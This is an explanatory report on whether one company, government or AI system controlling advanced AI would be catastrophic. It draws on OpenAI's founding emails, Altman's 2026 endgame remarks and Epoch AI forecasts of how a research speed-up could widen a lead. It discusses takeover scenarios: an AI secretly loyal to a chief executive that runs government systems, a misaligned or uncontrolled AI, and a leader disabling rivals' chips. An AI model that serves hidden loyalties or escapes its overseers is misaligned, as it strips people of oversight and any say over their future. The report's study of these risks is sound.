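# Arguments that concentrating advanced AI in one actor would be catastrophic

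## What does it mean for one actor to control advanced AI?

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and compete with one another. Some researchers fear that this competition will end with a winner. They argue that if one company, government, coalition or AI system controlled the most advanced AI, and nobody else could check it, the result would probably be a catastrophe. Others think a world with many AI powers would be even more dangerous. They worry about races that tempt developers to skimp on safety, and about proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to many actors, including some who would misuse them. Much of the dispute depends on what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), control and catastrophe.

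### Advanced AI and control over it

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do what a human mind can do, but definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores an AI from 0% to 100% using cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, arguing in part that human cognition is not general and that "cognitive" tasks leave out physical ones such as walking.

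In this report, "advanced AI" means AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most work that confers economic, military or political power. It need not have every human ability, since an AI might fail a test of spatial scanning that most adults pass and still design weapons, run a treasury and out-plan a general staff. "AGI" refers to AI at the human level, and "superintelligence" to AI far above it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* popularised the term, applies it to any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest.

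A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so control depends on both keeping the weights secret and having the chips. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, treat access to software and access to hardware as separate sources of advantage. A few companies already dominate the hardware. By Stead and Hobbs's figures, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

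An actor that has the weights and the chips still does not control an AI system unless the system does what the actor wants. An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers or users intend, and a company that owned a misaligned superintelligence would own it without controlling it. Even perfect alignment leaves open whose goals the system serves. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the first project to build AGI would have to write a constitution or specification for its AI to follow, and that the most obvious arrangement would give the project's governing board the final say on what that document means and when it changes. In the full sense, an actor controls advanced AI when it can run the systems, keep them from others and decide what they are for, and when the systems obey it.

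How much power an actor gains from controlling advanced AI depends on what AI everyone else has. In a multipolar outcome, several independent actors have AI strong enough to constrain one another. In a unipolar outcome, one actor controls AI so much stronger than anyone else's that no rival or coalition can check it. The number of AI companies is a poor guide to which outcome has occurred, since two companies can be enough for a multipolar outcome, and the outcome is unipolar even with fifty if one is far enough ahead.

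A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Forethought suggests this could include automating more than 99% of the economy, raising an army very quickly, disarming every other military power without bloodshed, and stopping anyone else from building superintelligence by sabotage, persuasion or force. The list is speculative, as Forethought acknowledges. Forethought also stresses that the advantage is an ability, which the holder might decline to use. A project in that position would publish its weights or hand them to political leaders only by choice.

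The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. A nuclear-armed state, for example, can devastate its enemies but cannot dictate terms to those that could devastate it in return.

### Bostrom's singleton

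The broadest concept in this area is the singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory.

The definition doesn't specify what form the agency must take. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine, provided that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom even counts a moral code that spreads to everybody and enforces itself, if it coordinates behaviour tightly enough. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

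A singleton could contain many different people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does now, and Bostrom warns against picturing it as one enormous, drab bureaucracy. A machine acting as the singleton might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that the inhabitants barely noticed it.

Every singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, and Bostrom counts this in its favour. His main worry is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When an ordinary state adopts a ruinous economic system, rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, foreign technology comes in, and reformers can point to a neighbour that does better. None of these correctives would operate under a bad singleton, although a good one might reduce the risk by deliberately maintaining a diversity of societies within itself. Bostrom thought that intelligent life from Earth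 would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that it might then remain stable for ever.

"Singleton" is a broader term than "unipolar outcome", because a universal moral code could be a singleton without any actor having a lead in AI. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. Someone who thinks that concentrating AI would be catastrophic therefore has to show that the singletons AI is likely to produce are mostly bad.

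### Who the single actor might be

People often imagine this actor as a company. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely of the candidates it considers to become a de facto world government, because the government of its home country starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take it over by force once the danger is clear. If a company got that far, its AI would by default answer to the chief executive or to the firm's governance structure, and the chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it.

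A head of government faces no stronger domestic authority that could step in. Such leaders have traditionally been limited by their need for a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, but Stead and Hobbs point out that loyal AI systems could weaken or displace that coalition.

Governments and companies may also work together, which can make it hard to tell which is in charge. Rose Hadshar illustrates this with an invented scenario in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Afraid of being overtaken by China, the US government puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and laboratory executives. A firm called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers. By 2035 the systems of Apex and one other company draft most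 of the council's proposals and evaluate the options. The state is formally the single actor in control, but the executives of the two firms get their way without having to seize power.

An international body has more defenders than any other candidate. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively calls such a project the most desirable feasible way to govern the transition to superintelligence, but lists concentration of power among its concerns. If one member government turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it from within, which is a real protection. But the concern is reasonable, because a consortium would have more hard power than any single member and could include the entire semiconductor supply chain, so outsiders would find it harder to resist.

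The last candidate is an AI that nobody controls, because its makers either lost control or gave it away. Hadshar leaves this case out of her profile but concedes that it is hard to separate cleanly from the human ones, since many scenarios would involve some of both. In a forum post announcing the profile, *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration*, she reports that people in the field disagree about nearly all of this. Some mostly fear a company chief and others a head of state. Some are thinking of one ruler or a handful, while others would worry just as much about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power.

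The differences matter because a defence against one of these actors can strengthen another. Hadshar gives the example of government oversight of AI companies, which might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

### Three degrees of concentration

"A single AGI project" can mean very different amounts of power. If the United States and its allies merged their developers into one project while China continued its own, the alliance would have a single project, but the world would still be multipolar.

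Even if one project led all others, including both allies and adversaries, those behind would still have some ways to pressure it. Forethought mentions that they could threaten war or threaten to withhold components essential for making chips. Either threat might force a leading country to share its model weights.

The outcome is strictly unipolar only when those levers stop working and nobody can resist the one actor. The world is far from that today. Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, and Hadshar puts that revenue at around 0.6% of world GDP. She adds that even an actor that used AI to seize a powerful government would not yet make all the important decisions about the future, because no institution today does. Whether a lead in AI could give one actor that much control depends mostly on how fast and how far its systems improved before others caught up.

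The claim that nobody should be able to rule the world with AI does not imply that Western AI companies should not merge, though people who conflate these degrees of control tend to move from the first claim to the second. *AI centralization and the one ring*, which is deliberately one-sided about the dangers of a single dominant project, opens by granting that such a project might be inevitable or even the best available option, since decentralised development could make it harder to maintain high safety standards. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* calls the effects of a merger "very unclear", with a tentative best guess that centralising would be bad on balance. A person could fear a unipolar world and still support a merger, thinking that a well-supervised joint project was less likely to lead there than a race.

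### What would count as a catastrophe

The death of all or most of humanity would count as catastrophic, and so would a permanent dystopia in which people could neither influence nor end the rule they lived under. How long the harm lasts matters a great deal. One of Hadshar's examples of unchecked power is the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Their rule ended when the Vietnamese army drove them out, but a regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign army to fear and might never end.

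Hadshar defines extreme power concentration as a small number of people making all of the important decisions about the future. Stead and Hobbs use a stricter definition with three steps: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power; that actor or group uses it to severely disempower a majority of people; and the disempowerment becomes entrenched in a self-sustaining order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Writers on the subject call the last step lock-in, a state in which values, rulers or institutions persist for a very long time because the processes that would change them no longer work. A benevolent autocrat who held all the power but left everyone else's freedoms alone would meet Hadshar's definition but not, or not yet, Stead and Hobbs's.

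Hadshar allows that people without any political power might still live in better material conditions than today's very richest, and that rulers who could never lose office would have less reason to torture dissidents. She does not find these points very reassuring. Whether a rich, gently governed and permanently powerless humanity has suffered a catastrophe depends on whether having a say in government matters for its own sake or only as protection against tyranny, and philosophers disagree about that. Someone could leave that question open and still think a gentle autocrat is unlikely.

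None of these definitions establishes that a unipolar outcome would be catastrophic. "Unipolar" describes who is strong, while Stead and Hobbs describe a harm, and getting from one to the other takes an argument. Hadshar is candid about how unfinished the argument is. In her forum post she writes that what persuades her most is common sense plus a dislike of the feel of a universe with one dominant actor, and she calls this "very woolly". The more specific case has five parts:

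- One alignment error would have nothing to contain it. The leading system would be a single point of failure, a component whose failure brings down the whole because nothing independent can take over.
- The holder of the power could abuse it without resistance from outside.
- Someone worse could steal the project or capture it.
- One group's values could become permanent.
- Pluralism could disappear, meaning the coexistence of independent groups with the power to live by, test and argue for different values, and with it a way of finding errors.

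## How did fear of an AGI dictatorship shape the companies building AI?

Fear of a single winner in AI predates several of the companies now competing to build it, and was part of the reason at least one of them was founded. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, the London laboratory that Demis Hassabis co-founded, the year before. Altman suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

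OpenAI came out of this exchange. Musk later sued it, and the lawsuit and OpenAI's public replies made many private emails public, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects in order. In June 2015 Altman wrote that the mission would be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". But he also proposed that five people govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that required when it was unclear. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

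By March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, had made a case for distribution that people still use. He wrote in reply to a *Wired* fact-checker that many agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check". This argument favors a multipolar world, although Brockman added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers.

The founders were willing to limit what they shared, however. That January a correspondent whose name the archive redacts had told Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, agreed that the group should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered, "Yup". But people who cannot build or run a system themselves depend on those who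 can to share its benefits.

Besides dictatorship, OpenAI's founders feared that an AGI might escape human control altogether. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) describes this fear as a motive for founding OpenAI and reports that the founders trusted a nonprofit to guard against it more than they trusted a commercial laboratory like Google's. The two fears are easy to confuse because in 2015 both centered on Google.

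### Musk and DeepMind's "one mind"

Musk made his best-known remark on the subject in February 2016, when Brockman asked him how much to offer recruits whom Google and Facebook also wanted. Musk told him to offer more, since OpenAI would otherwise "get whipped by Deepmind". He said that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later, he told *The New York Times* that AI's power should not be "controlled by any one company or person", and that he and the others had created OpenAI for this reason.

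Musk doesn't say in the email what Hassabis had said or done to deserve the description, and no reply from Hassabis appears with it. Hassabis's best-known proposal only weakly supports the charge. According to Inc. Russia, he suggested about ten years ago that AI research could be organised like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund and govern together. A CERN for AI would be a single project, but its member states would share control, so it would be far from one mind ruling the world.

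The little evidence about how DeepMind treated its new rival, OpenAI, comes entirely from OpenAI's side. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to try to kill it. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* takes this to mean that DeepMind did not welcome the competition. That may well be right, but companies commonly bid high to hire or keep scarce researchers, so such offers would be weak evidence about DeepMind's plans for the world.

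### The 2017 fight over control of OpenAI

In 2017 the founders began to suspect one another in the same way. While working on a project to play the video game Dota, they had learned that they needed far more computing power than they had expected, and in July Sutskever estimated that AGI would require somewhat less than $10 billion of hardware. A charity was very unlikely to raise that much. Musk and the others agreed that a for-profit company was the next step, then argued for about six weeks over who would control it.

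*Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. OpenAI published this account in response to one of Musk's court filings and had a strong motive to make him look grasping. But the account includes much of the correspondence, which shows that Musk's position was more complicated than "absolute control". His plan gave him the right to appoint four directors and the other founders the right to appoint three. He would "unequivocally have initial control", but this would "change quickly" as the board grew to twelve members, or about sixteen if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". By then he would have about a quarter of the influence, which he called his minimum comfort level.

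In late August Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, summarised what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. They would accept Musk having near-full control in the early years if he put in five to ten hours a week. But they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI if the company created it, with power guaranteed to spread after two or three years. Musk found this "very annoying" and asked Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

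On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that the current terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they said his conduct during the negotiation suggested otherwise. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated being one. They feared he would keep his control once the company made real progress, "despite current intent to the contrary". They shared his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

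Musk had apparently offered the others one safeguard, that they could always quit. They rejected it, writing that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual in it. Their point was that a threat to resign only restrains a leader who still needs the people making it, and researchers lose that leverage at about the time it would matter most.

In the letter, Brockman and Sutskever were just as frank about themselves and Altman. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had made them careless about control. They credited Altman with holding firm when they were ready to ignore the question, but told him that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement either. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it connect to your political goals?"

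Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying. OpenAI remained a nonprofit for the time being. In January 2018 Musk warned that everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance" without drastic action. The researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Musk's company Tesla, which could pay for it. Musk agreed that this was the only path with any hope of making a "counterweight to Google", though he thought it would probably fail. OpenAI's staff refused, and Musk left in February.

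### The Charter of 2018

Brockman had written to Musk that January that OpenAI's "fiduciary duty should be to humanity". The Charter OpenAI published a few months later included a version of the phrase, which Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) quotes as "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The Charter also committed OpenAI to use any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power".

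Under another clause of the Charter, if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Brockman likewise said that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", so long as AGI went well for humanity. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes this remark to defend nonprofit control of OpenAI.

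These two commitments are in tension. The promise to assist a leader is meant to stop developers from racing and cutting corners on safety, but keeping it would give the leading project a second laboratory's staff and computers when it was already pulling ahead. That makes sense if the main fear is an unsafe AGI, but someone who mainly fears a single ruler would first want to know much more about the leader. The Charter also left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was value-aligned, which is easy to doubt about a competitor, and the founders had doubted it about Hassabis, then Musk, then Altman.

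In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns and put it under the nonprofit's control. Years later, Altman told Musk that he had seen no other way to raise the money and still be able to "give the AGI to humanity", and he pointed out that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it. Giving the AGI away and cancelling the equity would both still depend on the people in charge choosing to do so.

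### What the lawsuit brought out

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is about whether the company betrayed its founding purpose, so no ruling on it could settle whether one company's control of AGI would be a disaster. The lawsuit is useful here because its documents let outsiders compare what the founders said publicly with what they told each other.

One of these, an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022, counts against the public story. It became public in the 2026 proceedings, and the software developer Simon Willison quotes it in a July 2026 blog post (Willison, 2026). Altman wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that people could run on their own machines. He wanted to do it before the rival firm Stability or someone else did, and among the benefits he listed was that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". A release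 like this spreads a modest capability widely, which looks like what the founders had promised, but it also reduces the number of competitors at the top, where a check on OpenAI would have to come from.

The published emails, which date from 2015 to 2018, contain much less evidence about the other companies, and nothing in them shows that xAI or Anthropic began the way OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's chronology, Musk started xAI in March 2023. That is equally consistent with his earlier wish for a counterweight to Google and with his wish to be in charge of one. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it has always presented itself primarily as a safety company. Fear of unsafe AI is different from fear of one-man rule, and a company could be founded to put careful people at the frontier without its founders fearing a dictator.

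### Altman's warnings in 2026

OpenAI's *Our principles*, which Altman published in April 2026, presents a choice between a future in which "a small handful of companies" hold power by controlling superintelligence and one in which people hold it in a decentralised way. OpenAI promises to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few", almost the same words Altman used in his 2015 draft of the founding announcement.

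The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* objects to this, noting that Altman contrasts a few companies with the people but leaves out a third possibility, many competing providers. His remedy is access, and OpenAI could supply everybody on Earth and remain the central provider. The objection is a good one, because a customer with a subscription can use a system but cannot keep it from others or decide what it is for. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (2026), by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, compared AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. The comparison may make the weakness plainer than they intended, since electric light and refrigeration changed the lives of the town's families without giving them any control over the power station.

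In August Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI, leaving everyone else without a say. He thought fear of AI escaping human control could itself bring this about, because people who are frightened enough feel "a need to protect the world" and become willing to give up a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, reads this as a thinly veiled attack on Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wants stronger government regulation. That may be right, but the argument deserves an answer either way. Someone convinced that a careless rival will kill everyone, or that a rival will become a dictator, has a reason to seize control first, and sincerity makes such a person more dangerous. OpenAI's founders began from roughly the second position, and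 OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed.

In October Altman went further, in front of his staff. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* broke the story. Some later accounts describe a memo, but what Altman gave was a talk: according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), the report rests on two people who knew what he had said at a staff meeting, and OpenAI has issued no strategy document to match. He described these possible outcomes:

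- **An international agency.** A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect the most powerful systems before release and monitor the use of computing power. OpenAI had proposed something similar in May 2023, and Altman reportedly prefers it.
- **The "Demis plan".** The leading laboratories would merge into one organisation, or work under one, on the model of CERN.
- **The "Eliezer plan".** One developer would build an AI that improves itself, gain an overwhelming economic lead, and use it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on.

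"Obviously I think that one's terrible," Altman said of the last scenario, according to The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, though "terrifying" has also circulated. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) treats "melting the chips" as a metaphor for cutting off rivals' supply, while HK01's *OpenAI行政總裁奧特曼預判AI三種終局 最壞可癱瘓公司硬件算力* allows for actual sabotage. The scenario's name refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has long warned that uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone. According to HK01, he once argued that whoever got superintelligence first would have to act decisively to stop others from building dangerous versions. Yudkowsky's aim was to prevent extinction, so his name is an odd fit for a company that crushes its competitors for profit. One of The Information's sources said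 some employees took the name as a dig at Anthropic, which they associated with Yudkowsky.

At the same meeting, Altman reportedly said that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind its competitors while the world worked out an agreement. He hoped to choose one of the paths within a year. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were setting up a self-regulatory body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia oppose it, arguing that it would shield the biggest laboratories from smaller competitors. They have commercial reasons to say so, but an incumbent could certainly use a safety standard that way.

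On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. They argued that the limits had to be shared because a cautious laboratory acting alone would fall behind, and said that OpenAI's pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should fall, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

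### How much the founders' fear can prove

Brockman and Sutskever's letter of September 2017 is the best evidence that the fear was sincere. They wrote it privately, with no audience to impress, and objected to terms that would have brought them money and a famous partner. As a result, they lost Musk's promise of further funding.

But the fear also served the interests of everyone who voiced it. It gave Altman a reason to build AGI before Google, and Musk a reason to want OpenAI inside Tesla. Two months before Sutskever warned Musk about dictatorship, he wrote that OpenAI needed, among other things, to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He may have believed that a well-governed nonprofit could safely hold such a lead, and Hassabis might have said the same about DeepMind.

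Fear of an AGI dictatorship also increased the number of companies trying to build advanced AI. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI partly because they did not want Google to be the only one, and when Musk left, he announced that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. It is hard to know how much difference the fear made, because Google would have had some rivals anyway. Facebook was already investing heavily in AI, and China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in the field by 2030. Whether the extra rivals made the world safer depends on whether a race is more dangerous than a monopoly.

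The founders' fear does not show that they were right about the danger. Their closeness to the technology gives their opinion some weight, but it did not make them good forecasters. In July 2017, Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. In December 2018, Musk put the chance that OpenAI would be relevant beside DeepMind and Google at 0%, "Not 1%", unless it dramatically changed its execution and resources. OpenAI did change, raised billions, and caught up, so his forecast was never properly tested. But its success in catching up is some evidence that Google's lead in 2018 was not already decisive.

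The most important premise is that a leading AI project could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it, and the founders mostly took this for granted. Sutskever wrote about a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in AI capability that could produce such a lead, but he discussed only what would follow if one occurred.

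## Could one actor get far enough ahead to dominate the rest?

A lead in technology rarely gives one company or country power over all the others. Rivals copy the technology, hire people who know how it works, or develop an alternative. People who expect AI to be different mostly do so because AI can do AI research. If better AI speeds up research, the leader speeds up first, and a three-month lead amounts to more and more progress. The leader can then keep its best systems to itself and use them to gain money, weapons or influence before anyone else has anything comparable.

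A leading actor could fail to dominate the rest for several reasons. Research might not speed up much, rivals might speed up at the same time, and even a brilliant AI might need years to build the factories and armies that power usually requires.

### Cotra's argument about companies

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) first argues that people will depend on AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use it to find and patch security holes that someone else's AI might find first. Auditors may need it to catch AI-run fraud, and the public may need it to filter out propaganda that could persuade them of almost anything. If drones can hunt down anyone anywhere, police forces may need drones and AI surveillance of their own. Eventually every army would depend on AI to defend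 it against other armies' AI.

Cotra thinks this would be precarious even if all the AI were aligned. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been within a few months of one another for a couple of years. If AI enormously accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months would mean a much larger gap in capability. She sees "a good chance" that a company slightly ahead when AI matches human researchers would soon have systems vastly more powerful than any competitor's. Neither public institutions nor other companies' AI could then defend people against those systems. If the leader were Anthropic, she writes, people might be forced to rely entirely on its Claude models for protection against Claude.

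The company could use this position in two ways. It could sell its AI to the police and the military, which would come to depend on a single supplier. If the AI was secretly loyal to the chief executive, AI systems working for him or her would in effect be running the government. Or the company could keep a vast workforce of superintelligent AI to itself and quickly develop weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra calls the second route plausible if progress is fast enough.

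For a company seeking dominance, selling AI to governments looks easier than developing weapons in secret. The company would have to build and test the weapons, which takes factories, land and people who might reveal the project. A government that buys the best available AI can become dependent on the seller without anyone breaking a law.

Cotra doubts that keeping several companies equally advanced would solve the problem, because it would be hard to arrange and a tighter race would leave each company less time for safety. She prefers rules about which models companies may keep for themselves and whom those models obey.

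One developer has already held back an advanced model to a limited extent. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could discover software vulnerabilities on its own. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that partner organisations were already using the model to find and fix bugs before its public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos. The partners used their early access for defence, but an attacker with sole access to the same model could have used it to find vulnerabilities to exploit.

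### What three months could be worth

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines models' results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best models have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 a year before that.

At 15 points a year, a three-month lead equals 3.75 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Suppose the leader then automates its research and improves ten times faster, at 150 points a year, while its rival follows the same path three months behind. When the rival reaches the point where the leader sped up, the leader is 37.5 points ahead.

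That is close to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored about 126 in Epoch AI's data, and its GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 and came out three and a half years later. A lead that now means having a slightly better model would mean something like having Astra while everyone else had GPT-4.

The result depends heavily on what the rival does and how long the burst lasts, as some arithmetic on the same numbers shows:

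| What happens | Lead at the start | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 3.75 points | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| The leader speeds up tenfold, and the rival does so three months later | 3.75 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| The same, but each developer's burst lasts only three months | 3.75 | 37.5 | 3.75 |
| Both speed up tenfold on the same day | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Even with a permanent tenfold speed-up, the lead stops growing after three months unless the leader keeps accelerating. If the speed-up is temporary, the gap shrinks back to its earlier size, but the leader has had a few months to do something irreversible.

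If the leader and its rival speed up together, the leader gains no advantage, so it matters a great deal whether the leader keeps its research AI internal. A rival that could rent the same AI, or had built its own by then, would speed up too. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* reports that the major US laboratories have all begun to automate large parts of their research, so a leader may not get three months of acceleration to itself.

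The tenfold figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which experts gave a 20% chance that "effective compute", which combines computing power with software efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave it 8%. If a threefold speed-up carried over to the index, the lead in the example would peak at about 11 points.

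The example also assumes that a point means the same at 200 as at 150, though no AI has scored 200. The index measures performance on tests, and nobody knows how many points an actor would need to disarm a nuclear power, or whether any number would be enough.

### How close the developers are now

GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and that the median model led for about seven weeks.

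The count somewhat overstates how often the lead passes from one company to another, because it appears to count models, and companies often beat their own records. For example, OpenAI's o1 follows OpenAI's o1-mini on Epoch AI's list of record-setting models.

Still, the companies are very close. In Epoch AI's data up to June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, ranked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 joint first on its index.

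Developers outside the leading group are only slightly further behind. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. Its separate comparison, covering models up to December 2025, put Chinese developers four to fourteen months behind American ones, with an average of seven months.

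Nobody appears to have a decisive strategic advantage today, and the longest lead on record ended without producing one. But this doesn't refute Cotra's argument, which starts from the fact that the companies are close. If open developers still needed four months to catch up while the frontier moved ten times faster, they would be 50 points behind. The scores also come mostly from released models, so a laboratory could have a larger internal lead that the rankings don't show.

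The trend itself is more useful evidence. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. If AI were already strongly accelerating AI research, the line should bend upwards. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason not to rely too much on this evidence. In its model, improvements can start to compound from one generation of AI to the next before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid without compounding.

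### Would the acceleration keep itself going?

Cunningham and his co-authors, a group of economists, tried to work out how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if developers added no more people or chips, and call this "self-sustaining acceleration". In their simplified condition, three quantities multiplied together must exceed 1:

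- **The return to research.** This is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort going into them have both roughly tripled each year.
- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** They estimate this at about 6.5, which means that a 15% gain in efficiency adds roughly one point to the index.
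- **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much one more point on the index adds to research effort, and there is almost no direct evidence about it.

For progress to speed up, the third number has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, because the first two multiply to 6.5. Improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Gaining one point on the index takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, and after that gain researchers need about 15% more effort to keep progress going at the same rate. If the extra point adds more than 15% to their effort, progress speeds up.

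Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it is getting stronger.

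They stress that this calculation is rough, and it could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold gain is self-reported and very likely too high. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point. But they mention a newer estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, instead of three times. Using that number in their formula and leaving the rest unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, so their 9% would be enough.

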